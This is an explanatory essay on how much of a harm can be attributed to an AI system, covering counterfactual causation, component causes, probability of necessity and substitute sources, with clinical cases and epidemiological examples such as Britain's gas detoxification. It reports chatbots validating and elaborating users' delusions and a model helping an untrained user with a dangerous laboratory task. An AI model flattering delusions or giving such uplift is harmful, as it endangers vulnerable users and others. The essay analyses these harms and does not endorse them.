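# Amplification and causation: how much of a harm can be attributed to an AI system

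## What is the difference between causing a harm and amplifying it?

Attributing a harm to an AI system means estimating how much of the harm would have happened without it. The question comes up mostly with chatbots, after a user has fallen ill, hurt someone or acted on bad information. Very often the user was at risk before the first message. Some had a history of mental illness, some had already decided to do harm, and many could have got similar help from a search engine or a friend. People therefore often reply that the AI only amplified what was already there and did not cause the harm. Psychiatrists have made this argument about delusions, but it would apply equally to a cyberattack or an election.

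Three invented cases illustrate the question. Martin is 34. At 22 he had a psychotic episode, in which he lost contact with reality and believed that strangers were sending him coded signals. He has been well for most of the time since. This winter he starts talking to a chatbot at night, and it responds to his ideas about hidden messages as if they were discoveries. Over four months the ideas grow and he sleeps less and less. In the fifth month his sister takes him to hospital. Dana, who has no scientific training, wants to carry out a dangerous laboratory task. She asks a model for help each time a step fails, and gets further than she ever had alone. Ruth already leans towards one of two candidates for mayor. She spends twenty minutes asking a chatbot about that candidate and comes away sure of her vote.

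Martin's earlier episode, Dana's plan and Ruth's leaning are predispositions, meaning risks or intentions that the users had before using the AI. The counterfactual is what would have happened to them without the AI. For Dana, "without the AI" could mean with no internet, with a search engine or with last year's model, and the alternative an investigator picks is the baseline. The search engine is also a substitute, meaning another source of the same help or influence. The AI's marginal contribution is the outcome with the AI minus the outcome at the stated baseline. When the outcome is a probability of harm, that difference is the marginal risk.

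The choice of baseline can change the answer a good deal. *AI Psychosis?*, an essay by Halassa that draws on clinical experience, compares chatbots with private journals and online forums. A journal only records thoughts, and a forum offers some agreement from like-minded people and occasional resistance, while a language model can take up any line of thought and elaborate on it. If Martin would otherwise have spent the winter filling notebooks, we need to estimate how much worse his four months with the chatbot were than four months of notebooks would have been.

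### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians have a compact way of putting this, the potential-outcomes model. Martin has two possible fifth months, one in which he has been using the chatbot and one in which he has not. In the notation of Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, $Y_{i,t}$ is the outcome for person $i$ under the exposure $t$, and $Y_{i,c}$ is the outcome for the same person at the same time under the comparison condition $c$. The exposure has an effect on that person if

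$$Y_{i,t} \neq Y_{i,c}$$

and the simplest measure of its size is the difference, $Y_{i,t} - Y_{i,c}$. Say that Martin spends 30 days in hospital with the chatbot and would have spent 10 without it. The effect is 20 days. His old illness is present in both outcomes. It may well explain why he was going to spend 10 days there anyway, and why a chatbot could do so much to him, but on its own it cannot make the two numbers differ.

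Martin's medical file records the 30 days, but there is no record of the 10 days he would have had without the chatbot, because he did use it. *Causal evidence in health decision making* gives the example of someone who puts an ice pack on a sports injury and can see the swelling the next day, but not the swelling there would have been without the ice. Höfler treats this as a problem of missing data, with at least half the data always missing. He allows an exception for cases such as a bullet that ballistics can match to a particular gun, though even then it would take an autopsy to rule out that the victim died of heart failure at that very moment.

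Chat logs record what Martin typed and the replies he got, sometimes in painful detail, and can show the order in which ideas appeared. Unlike the bullet, they don't provide a physical match to a cause, and they don't show what he would have believed in March if he had spent the winter alone. Researchers therefore estimate average effects by comparing people who had the exposure with similar people who did not. Even a good estimate of the average may not show whether Martin was one of the people affected.

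### Amplifying as a way of causing

The San Francisco psychiatrist Keith Sakata drew the usual distinction between causing a harm and amplifying it in *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, published in the newsletter Slow Boring. He had described a dozen patients whose chatbot use had worsened their recent psychotic episodes. He thought AI was not causing psychosis, since people came in with vulnerabilities, but was "accelerating and intensifying the severity". He then compared chatbots with cigarettes, which do not give every smoker lung cancer but raise the risk. This comparison undermines his distinction, because we still say that cigarettes cause cancer even though some smokers are more susceptible than others.

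An effect amplifies when it makes an existing tendency, symptom, plan or belief stronger, faster or more likely to end in harm. Each of these is a difference between two potential outcomes. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests in a UCSF article (2026) that perhaps some patients were always going to get ill, but got ill sooner or more severely with the chatbot than they would have otherwise. If Martin would have relapsed later, less severely or not at all without the chatbot, then the chatbot made a difference to his relapse, however vulnerable he was.

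This is close to how several disciplines already define a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the work of the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote, "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference". In the last version of his theory, the difference could be to whether, when or how an event occurs. According to Höfler, courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise not have happened or would have happened later. *Are social causes so different from all other causes?* quotes the epidemiologists Rothman and Greenland, who say a cause must have been necessary for the disease "at the moment it occurred, given that other conditions are fixed". When the chatbot is under examination, Martin's history is one of those fixed conditions. His history also passes the test if the chatbot is held fixed instead, since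 one relapse can have several causes.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a good objection. In his example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affected when the fire came and how it burned, but we wouldn't ordinarily call it a cause of the fire, only of the delay. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could hasten or deepen Martin's psychosis without causing it.

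Bennett is surely right about how people talk, but the main implication is that one should name the effect carefully. "The chatbot caused Martin's illness" is false if the illness dates from when he was 22. "The chatbot caused this relapse" is true if he would otherwise have stayed well this year. "The chatbot turned ten days in hospital into thirty" can be true even if a relapse was already on its way, and he may have lost his job because of the extra twenty days. Besides, people readily say that a killer caused the victim's death, even though the victim would have died eventually.

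Suppose a model raised Dana's chance of success from 1 in 100 to 20 in 100. Its help is like turning the dial in an example from Lewis, where a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter and the dial sets how many clicks will trigger it. Someone turns the dial so that an explosion becomes much likelier, and the bomb goes off. It might have gone off at the old setting too, so it isn't true that there would have been no explosion without the turn, but turning the dial was still among the causes. Lewis required that the chance would have been *much* lower without the cause, and Ruth's case shows why "much" matters. Suppose she was 95 per cent likely to vote for her candidate and the conversation made it 97. The chatbot then has a very weak claim to have caused her vote, but across a million voters just like her, the same two-point increase would add about 20,000 votes.

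### When the AI made no difference

Sometimes the harm would have happened in the same form without the AI system. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, gives an example in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). A person who is developing schizophrenia grows suspicious of everything and starts to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. That person would probably develop schizophrenia without the chatbot too, and earlier patients had similar delusions about radio and television. Torous contrasts this with a patient who has an established diagnosis and is managing well, until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps him up all night and he begins to sleep less and withdraw from people.

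Torous and two co-authors call the chatbot the "object" of the delusion in the example of emerging schizophrenia and an "amplifier" in the case of the stable patient. They also describe a "catalyst", which sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it, and a "co-author", which encourages risky acts through a story that develops over time. Torous wants clinicians to ask, "Is the AI the catalyst here, or is it not?" That question is sensible for new illness but too narrow as a general test of harm, because the answer is "no" both for the stable patient who relapses and for the person whose schizophrenia was coming regardless.

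In other cases the AI use is a symptom. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when a manic phase is beginning, but the showers do not cause the mania. If Martin's relapse had already begun in November, and he was talking to a chatbot at three in the morning because he could no longer sleep, the conversations may also have been a symptom.

In a well-known puzzle about preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, but nearly everyone says that Suzy broke it. Similarly, if Dana would have found identical instructions through a search engine that afternoon, the model's marginal contribution is close to zero, but the instructions she followed still came from the model. Philosophers have spent decades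 trying to fit such cases into theories that define a cause by the difference it makes. Subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway is the right way to measure what the AI added, but it does not settle every question about the model's part in the event.

### Confounding and reverse causation

AI use can be correlated with a harm whether or not it causes the harm. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 adults, found that the odds of at least moderate depression were 30 per cent greater among people who used generative AI every day. (Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it.) Daily use may make people more depressed. Or depressed people may turn to chatbots more, perhaps because they are awake and alone at odd hours, which would be reverse causation. Or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both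 the low mood and the free time to use chatbots, which would be confounding. The survey result is compatible with any of these explanations, or with a mixture.

In psychosis, causation quite likely runs in both directions. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, it is equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then makes their condition worse. Chatbot use may still have a real effect even if the vulnerability came first, but that effect is hard to measure, because Martin's bad sleep in January may be partly a result of December's conversations and partly the reason for January's.

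The cleanest remedy is to assign the exposure at random. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, neither a lost job nor an early relapse can influence which group a person joins, and in a large enough trial the two groups will be similar. No ethics committee would approve randomly assigning someone to a winter like Martin's. Researchers who can only observe must measure the likely confounders and adjust for them. Höfler advises them to assume, in many practical situations, that the confounders they did not measure still cause substantial bias.

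Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient whose delusions had several possible causes besides ChatGPT. She was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and a stimulant prescription for attention-deficit disorder, and she had built up a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. Over another sleepless night, she became convinced that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself, while ChatGPT's replies included "You're not crazy." She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication, but the delusions returned three months later. By then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had lost sleep because of air travel, and she was using ChatGPT heavily again, although this time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

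Pierre and colleagues use the case to support both sides. They concluded from the logs of the first episode that the chatbot had helped the delusions form. They also cite the second episode in support of the opposing view, that if chatbots merely reinforce or exacerbate existing delusions, their role "might be more coincidental than causal". The second episode does suggest that she could fall ill without much encouragement from a chatbot. But this wording conflates exacerbation with coincidence. If a chatbot exacerbates a delusion, it has changed something, so its role is not coincidental.

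### Difference, size and responsibility

Arguments about amplification usually treat three questions as one: whether the AI made a difference, how large the difference was, and who is responsible for it. Someone who says the AI "only amplified" a harm concedes that it made a difference. They also suggest that the difference was small, which needs evidence, and that only the user is responsible, which needs a different kind of argument.

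For a whole population, size has a formula. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) breaks the expected harm from any one route to disaster into the number of attempts $N$, the probability $P$ that an attempt succeeds, and the harm $h$ done by each success. What the AI adds is

$$\Delta E[H] = (N_{\text{AI}} \times P_{\text{AI}} \times h_{\text{AI}}) - (N_0 \times P_0 \times h_0)$$

where the zeros mark the baseline. Invent some numbers for people like Dana. Without AI, 100 of them try in a year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success injures 50 people, so the expected toll is 50. With AI, 120 try and 2 per cent succeed, and the toll is 120. The AI added 70. Charging it with all 120 would be wrong, and so would charging it with none on the ground that people like Dana were around before it.

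An outbreak in Norwegian hospitals in 2002 shows how widely the three answers can differ. *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Iversen, Hofmann and Aavitsland, 2008) traces it to mouth swabs that carried a bacterium harmless to most people. Investigators found the outbreak strain in 231 patients, of whom 71 died in hospital, all of them with a severe underlying disease. The swabs made a difference despite the patients' frailty, because with clean swabs there would have been no outbreak. The size of that difference is less certain. The investigators judged that the infection had probably contributed to at least 34 of the deaths, and hospital staff had probably enlarged the outbreak by reusing swabs meant for single use. On the question of responsibility, the police investigated the producer and pressed no charges, and the health directorate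 missed the deadline for an appeal, which has no bearing on what killed the patients. The producer paid about 4.5 million kroner in known settlements, 1.2 million of it without accepting responsibility.

Whether someone is responsible for a harm can also differ from whether they made a difference to it, even when no procedural accident intervenes. Philosophers often use the example of a gardener who fails to water the flowers while their owner is on holiday. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but only the gardener was supposed to do so.

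People can also be blamed for conduct that hasn't been proven to make a difference to the outcome. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the objection that the people in press reports were about to break down anyway. It imagines a man called John who agrees that flattering people on the verge of psychosis is dangerous, then tells his own fragile friends that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. John behaves badly whether or not his friends would have fallen ill without him. This judgement of his conduct seems right, and it could also apply to a company that knew its chatbot's replies would feed delusions like Martin's, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the harm caused. The supplement adds that some of the people had no history or warning signs and would not have become psychotic without the chatbot.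 However, it relies on news stories for this claim, and Torous cautions that such stories may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical context.

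## How can predisposition and AI use both be causes of the same harm?

Martin's vulnerability and his winter with the chatbot may both have been causes of his relapse. Much of modern epidemiology rests on a model from *Causes* (Rothman, 1976) in which several causes act together to produce a disease, so the question of which one was the real cause has no answer.

### Causes that need each other

In this model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease. Each member of the set is a component cause, and the set is not sufficient without it. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains the idea with a light switch. We think of the switch as what makes the light come on because it is usually the last component to change, but the light stays off if a storm has brought down the power line or the bulb has burned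 out. Components can also act years apart. For example, a head injury leaves someone with poor balance, and many years later that person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are both component causes, and perhaps the shoes and the lack of a handrail are too.

Suppose that Martin's relapse required his vulnerability, several weeks of short sleep, and a chatbot that kept agreeing with his ideas about hidden messages. If any of these had been missing, he would have stayed well this year. Together they were a sufficient cause, and the chatbot and the vulnerability were both components of it. A different combination, such as his vulnerability, a bereavement and a missed prescription, could have made him ill without a chatbot. So the chatbot could have been necessary for his relapse even if psychosis can occur without chatbots and no chatbot is sufficient to cause it alone.

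Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, distinguish causes that are states, such as carrying a gene, from causes that are events, such as smoking. A predisposition is a state, while a night of chatting with an AI is an event, which is often easier to do something about. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability, requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, which is found in most protein. Almost everyone eats such a diet, so the disease appears entirely genetic, but changing the diet prevents the disability.

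Which factor looks like the cause therefore depends partly on what varies among the people being observed. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that appears only in certain strains of fowl and only if the birds eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only one strain develops it. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn will think the trait is caused by yellow corn. People could easily disagree about chatbots in the same way. If everyone in a town used them heavily, those who fell ill would differ from their neighbours mainly in vulnerability, so vulnerability would look like the cause. In a clinic where every patient has a history of psychosis, chatbot use might look like the cause.

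### Why the shares add up to more than 100 per cent

Höfler considers Rothman's model more useful for clarifying concepts than for drawing inferences, since several mechanisms are often consistent with the same effect. But the model does explain why the shares of a harm attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100 per cent. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people followed for a year. The rate is 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If these differences are entirely causal, the last group's rate would fall from 12 to 3 without smoking, so smoking accounts for 75 per cent of their cases. Without alcohol it would fall from 12 to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67 per cent. The two shares add up to about 142 per cent.

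One of the 12 people would have developed cancer without either habit. The other 11 cases depended on smoking, drinking or both. Smoking accounts for 9 of those cases and alcohol for 8. These add up to 17, so at least 6 people must be in both counts, assuming neither habit ever protects anyone. Each of those people would have avoided cancer by giving up either habit.

In the 1970s, a paper from the US National Institutes of Health estimated that occupational exposures accounted for as much as 40 per cent of cancer. Some scientists objected that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cancers, leaving far less than 40 per cent for work. The estimate may well have been too high, but this objection could not show that it was, because a single cancer can count towards smoking, diet and a job. It is the same mistake to argue that chatbots can explain at most 1 per cent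 of some harm because predisposition explains 99 per cent.

Whether smoking and alcohol *interact* depends on the scale. On the additive scale, we add the differences. Drinking alone adds 2 cases to the background of 1 and smoking alone adds 3, so without interaction the rate for both would be 6. The actual rate is 12, so there is a strong interaction. On the multiplicative scale, we multiply the ratios. Drinking triples the rate and smoking quadruples it, and 3 times 4 is 12, so there is no interaction. The additive scale is better for counting people who came to harm, because the 6 cases above the additive prediction match the 6 people in both counts.

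### A million heavy users

In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 heavy users, 5 per cent of whom are predisposed to psychosis. The predisposed users' risk of a psychotic episode this year is 2 per cent without heavy use and 3 per cent with it. For the other users, the risks are 0.02 and 0.03 per cent. For now, we assume that heavy use causes all of each difference and never protects anyone.

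Three measures describe the effect. Write $R_1$ for the risk with heavy use and $R_0$ for the risk without it. The risk difference is $R_1 - R_0$ and the risk ratio, $RR$, is $R_1 / R_0$. The excess fraction is the share of cases among heavy users that exceeds the number expected without heavy use:

$$\text{excess fraction} = \frac{R_1 - R_0}{R_1} = \frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

| Invented figures for one year | Predisposed | Everyone else | All heavy users |
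|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cases without heavy use | 1,000 | 190 | 1,190 |
| Cases with heavy use | 1,500 | 285 | 1,785 |
| Extra cases | 500 | 95 | 595 |
| Risk difference (percentage points) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0595 |
| Risk ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Excess fraction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Heavy use causes one extra case for every 100 predisposed users and one for every 10,000 others. This difference doesn't show in the risk ratios, which are the same for both groups. The predisposed are a twentieth of the users but have 84 per cent of the extra cases. The company could fairly point out that two thirds of the 1,785 cases would have happened anyway, but heavy use caused the other 595.

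Without heavy use, there would be 500 fewer cases among the predisposed, down from 1,500. Without the predisposition, these 50,000 people would have the same 0.03 per cent risk as other heavy users, and only 15 cases would remain. Predisposition therefore accounts for 99 per cent of the cases in this group, and heavy use accounts for 33 per cent. In at least 485 of the 1,500 cases, the harm required both.

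How much harm the chatbot causes also depends on who uses it. If 1 per cent of the million were predisposed, the same chatbot would cause 199 extra cases, and if 10 per cent were, it would cause 1,090. Rothman and Greenland note that, in general, the strength of a cause depends on how common the factors it acts with are. A chatbot could therefore do more harm this year than last, with no change to the software, because more vulnerable people had started using it.

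### The chance that one person would have escaped

Say that Martin is one of the 1,500. How likely is it that he would have stayed well without heavy use? This is the probability of necessity, which Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, distinguished from other ways of measuring a cause. In the notation of Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a follow-up with almost the same name, it is

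$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\ Y = \text{true})$$

where $X$ is heavy use, $Y$ is falling ill, and $Y_{x'}$ is what would have happened without heavy use. It applies only to people who did use the chatbot heavily and did fall ill.

The obvious answer is one third, the excess fraction. Tian and Pearl show that $PN$ equals $(RR-1)/RR$ if there is no confounding and if the exposure never prevents the harm, an assumption they call monotonicity. If there is no confounding but the exposure might protect some people, the data give only a range. When the risk ratio is above 1, that range is

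$$1 - \frac{1}{RR} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - R_0}{R_1}\right)$$

For Martin's group, the lower limit is one third. The upper limit is 1, because 0.98 divided by 0.03 is far more than 1 and a probability can't exceed 1. The true value could be anywhere between these limits.

The range is so wide because the 500 extra cases are a net figure. Suppose the chatbot keeps some people well, perhaps by persuading them to see a doctor. If it protects 250 of the 1,000 who would otherwise have fallen ill, it must have harmed 750 others to bring the total to 1,500, and the probability of necessity is one half. If it protects all 1,000, it must have harmed all 1,500, and the probability is 1. Complete protection is far-fetched, but some protection is quite possible. If the totals stay the same, evidence that chatbots help some vulnerable people therefore makes it *more* likely that a chatbot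 harmed the ones who fell ill.

Confounding can move the answer in either direction. Suppose researchers compare predisposed heavy users with predisposed people who rarely use chatbots, and find risks of 3 and 2 per cent. But early symptoms had already driven some of the heavy users to the chatbot, and even without it their risk would have been 2.5 per cent. If no one is protected, the probability of necessity is then 0.5 divided by 3, or one sixth. Tian and Pearl express the correction as a second term:

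$$PN = \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)} + \frac{P(y \mid x') - P(y_{x'})}{P(x, y)}$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ and $P(y \mid x')$ are the observed risks in people with and without the exposure, $P(y_{x'})$ is the risk if nobody had the exposure, and $P(x,y)$ is the proportion of the population with both the exposure and the illness. In this example the first term is one third and the second is minus one sixth.

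Tian and Pearl's own example, with hypothetical data, goes the other way. Mr A chose to take a drug and died, and the manufacturer faces a lawsuit. In a randomised experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 without it, which would suggest a probability of only 12.5 per cent that the drug killed him. Outside the experiment, 2 of every 1,000 people who chose the drug died, and 28 of every 1,000 who avoided it. Take a population of 1,000 people who chose the drug and 1,000 who avoided it. If nobody had taken the drug, 28 of the 2,000 would have died, at the experiment's rate of 14 per 1,000. But 28 of the people who avoided it died anyway. So none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability that it killed Mr A is 100 per cent. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the figures to make the point, but the same logic applies to chatbots,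 and it is a reason to want both randomised trials and data on who chooses to use chatbots.

Knowing more about the users can also narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds from measurements of people's other characteristics, which for chatbot users could include psychiatric history. Suppose heavy use had prevented 95 cases among the 950,000 instead of causing 95. The pooled figures would show a net increase of 405 cases, but separate figures for the two groups would show that heavy use had caused at least 500. Partial knowledge of how the variables affect one another can also help, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

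If there is no confounding, a risk ratio above 2 puts the lower limit on the probability of causation above one half, and courts have often used that threshold to decide whether causation is "more likely than not". But a ratio of 1.5 doesn't prove that Martin's case falls short of that standard. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean tobacco ruling, points out that the formula gives only a minimum, so the probability may still be above one half when the ratio is below 2.

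Defenders of chatbots may reply that nearly everyone uses them without falling ill. This concerns what Pearl calls the probability of sufficiency, the chance that someone who was well and unexposed would have fallen ill if exposed. Among the predisposed people in the invented example, assuming no confounding and no protective effect, heavy use would make ill only 1 in 98 of those who were well without it. Yet a third of the predisposed heavy users who fell ill would have stayed well without heavy use. Pearl gives the example of a gunman who shoots someone from 1,000 metres away and cannot defend himself by saying that shots from that distance rarely hit.

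### Cases that the AI only hastened

The discussion so far has covered only whether someone fell ill within the year. Pearl deliberately left out when they fell ill. Greenland and Robins had already warned in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988) that counting cases up to a fixed date can miss many people whom an exposure harmed.

In Greenland and Robins's example, radiation from a nuclear weapons test reaches a group of military personnel. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, where 18 would have done so without the radiation, so the excess fraction is 6 in 24, or 25 per cent. The radiation may have caused mutations in six people and done nothing to the rest. Or it may have brought all 24 cases forward by five years, six of which would otherwise have developed after the 20-year mark. Greenland and Robins call the share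 of cases in which the exposure played any part the etiologic fraction. It is 25 per cent in the first scenario and 100 per cent in the second. Even with a larger study, we would need strong assumptions about how the disease develops to determine which had happened.

*How many are affected?* (Poole, 2010) discusses a hypothetical woman who develops liver cancer at the end of year 4 instead of year 8 because of a genetic deletion. The deletion raises her risk over a six-year follow-up but not over a twelve-year one, because she would have had cancer by then anyway. Whether she counts as an extra case therefore depends on how long a follow-up the investigator chooses.

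People who say a chatbot merely triggered someone's psychosis usually mean that the illness was coming and the chatbot set it off early. Suppose this is true of all 50,000 predisposed users, and that heavy use shortens the wait for each person's next episode by a third. Without heavy use, there would be 1,000 episodes a year at a steady pace, or 1,500 in the first 18 months. With heavy use, those 1,500 episodes happen in the first 12 months. The excess fraction is still one third, as before, but now the chatbot has hastened all 1,500 episodes, by three months on average. So if the chatbot was only a trigger in every case, it harmed three times as many people as one would estimate from the excess fraction, though many of them lost only a few weeks or months of health.

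Among predisposed people, AI use may often hasten a harm that would have happened later anyway. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, ask how often an exposed person will go on to complete a second sufficient cause that doesn't involve the exposure. Suppose the exposure needs one other component to cause the harm, the second route needs two different components, and each of the three is present in 40 per cent of people. Then 6.4 per cent of exposed people have both routes. If the routes share a component, only two need to be present, and the figure rises to 16 per cent. A vulnerability to psychosis is a shared component of this kind, because it could combine with chatbot use now or with a bereavement later.

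The etiologic fraction is a crude measure too. Greenland and Robins imagine a soldier in the First World War whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The fraction counts his death as fully caused by the machine gun, just as if he would otherwise have lived another 70 years. Where timing matters, they suggest measuring how much healthy time people lost, which researchers can estimate for a whole group if they have a good comparison group. "Triggering" an illness can likewise mean bringing it on a day early or several decades early, so a claim about triggering needs an estimate of how long the person would otherwise have stayed well. Severity needs a separate measure. If Martin's relapse would have begun on the same day anyway, but the chatbot lengthened his hospital stay from ten days to thirty, neither fraction would include the extra harm.

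### From a million users to one

Under the invented risks, heavy use led to 595 more cases this year among the million users, 500 of them among predisposed people. A programme that stopped predisposed people from using the chatbot heavily would have prevented most of the extra cases. These statements describe net changes in the population, so they hold even if the chatbot protected some people, or if some of the extra cases would have occurred later anyway.

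We can't tell from any of them whether Martin was one of the 500. Nor can we say that the chatbot was responsible for a third of his illness, because the 33 per cent is a share of cases. A relapse that needed both the vulnerability and the chatbot can't be divided into a part due to each, just as yellow shanks can't be divided between genes and corn. If we assume that there was no confounding, that heavy use protected nobody, and that Martin was typical of his group, then one third is at most the probability that he would have got through the year without an episode if he hadn't used the chatbot heavily. The probability that the chatbot brought his relapse forward could be much higher.

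He may not be typical, either. One third would probably be too high if his doctor had noted in November, before he first opened the chatbot, that the old suspicions were back, and it might be too low if he had been well for ten years on steady medication. Greenland (1999) complains in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* that experts present the population fraction as an individual's probability of causation so often that the error has entered judicial precedents and legislation. Poole argues that even perfect data, with no confounding and no protective effects, would not reveal how many individuals an exposure had affected, let alone which ones.

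## Does it matter that the user could have found the same help elsewhere?

Dana had a search engine, a library card and several other models. If any of these would have got her just as far, the model she used did not raise her chance of success. People often make this argument in defence of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that such models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet. Some AI statutes exempt public information on similar grounds.

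The availability argument is strongest when the substitute is close. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss would have kept very little from anyone. Even a model with a large lead may not keep it for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Defenders of the argument can add that refusing to answer denies help to the many students and researchers who ask the same questions, and that we don't hold libraries responsible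 for their readers' crimes. The argument also uses the right method, a counterfactual comparison.

### What would people have done instead?

However, the fact that Dana *could* have used a search engine doesn't tell us that she would have. The argument has a hidden premise, that people who could use a substitute would have done so, and would have done as well with it. Let $s$ be the share of users who would turn to the substitute if the AI were not there. Then

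$$\text{marginal effect} = p(\text{AI}) - \left[\,s \cdot p(\text{substitute}) + (1-s)\cdot p(\text{neither})\,\right]$$

where each $p$ is the chance of the harm under that condition. Suppose people like Dana succeed 10 per cent of the time with a model, 8 per cent with a search engine and never with neither. If all of them would have used the search engine, the model adds 2 percentage points. If half would have used it and half would have given up, the model adds 6.

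The same formula can be rearranged as

$$\left[\,p(\text{AI}) - p(\text{substitute})\,\right] + (1-s)\left[\,p(\text{substitute}) - p(\text{neither})\,\right]$$

The first part is how much better the AI is than the substitute, which is 2 points here. The second part comes from users who would have given up rather than use the substitute, and it is 4 points if they make up half of all users. An experiment that gives a model to one group and a search engine to another, and tells both to attempt the task, measures only the first part because it in effect sets $s$ to 1.

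The people who would switch are probably more persistent and more able than those who would give up, which strengthens the availability argument. $p(\text{substitute})$ therefore has to be the success rate among the switchers. Suppose the half who would switch succeed 16 per cent of the time with a search engine, and the other half would fail even if they used one. The average success rate with a search engine is still 8 per cent, but the model now adds only 2 points, because everyone who could have succeeded without it would have tried.

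A little direct evidence on how people respond to losing an AI tool comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the productivity of software developers there dropped by 8.7 per cent immediately after the block began. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that productivity recovered fairly quickly. Google searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, increased, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. So even an obstacle that people could get round in an afternoon had a measurable effect at first. But these were professionals with work to finish, and many were probably returning to ChatGPT itself, so the episode is weak evidence of how well other sources would have served them.

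### Britain's change of gas

Suicide researchers have argued about the same premise for decades. A common objection to restricting access to one method is that a person determined to die will find another. In the formula, this means $s$ is 1 and the alternative is just as lethal.

From the late 1950s, suppliers gradually replaced the poisonous gas used in British homes with non-poisonous gas. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clark and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was still increasing in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 per cent of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) had already found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the supply became less toxic. Kreitman thought that neither better psychiatric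 services nor voluntary agencies could have produced such a change.

Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators* gives counts for 1958 and 1977 that help show how many people switched to another method. These can be compared with Clark and Mayhew's counts.

| Suicides in England and Wales | 1958 | 1963 | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By domestic gas | 2,637 | about 2,290 | almost none | 8 |
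| By all other methods | 2,661 | about 3,430 | about 3,690 | 3,936 |
| Total | 5,298 | 5,714 | 3,693 | 3,944 |

Between 1958 and 1977, deaths by other methods rose by nearly half as much as gas deaths fell. Between 1963 and 1975, they rose by only about 12 per cent as much. The figures differ because most of the rise in other methods came before 1963, by which time gas deaths had fallen by only about 350, and some came after 1975, when hardly any gas deaths were left to replace. Switching methods can't easily explain either increase. I would not treat 12 per cent as the true figure either, since other methods might have become less common after 1963 if the gas had stayed toxic.

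The share of deaths replaced is also smaller than the share of people who switched, because some who switched will have tried a less dangerous method and survived. Switching varied between groups. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) found that a rise in one other method partly offset the fall among women and younger men. Older men hardly switched, even though doctors prescribed them more of the drugs that made the alternative possible.

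Other countries' totals are harder to interpret. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. After the change of gas, suicide by other methods rose in eight countries, fell in two and did not clearly change in three. Some of the rises were far too large for switching to explain. In Belgium, deaths by other methods rose by about 5.9 per 100,000 people while gas deaths fell by 0.6, so switching could explain at most a tenth of the increase.

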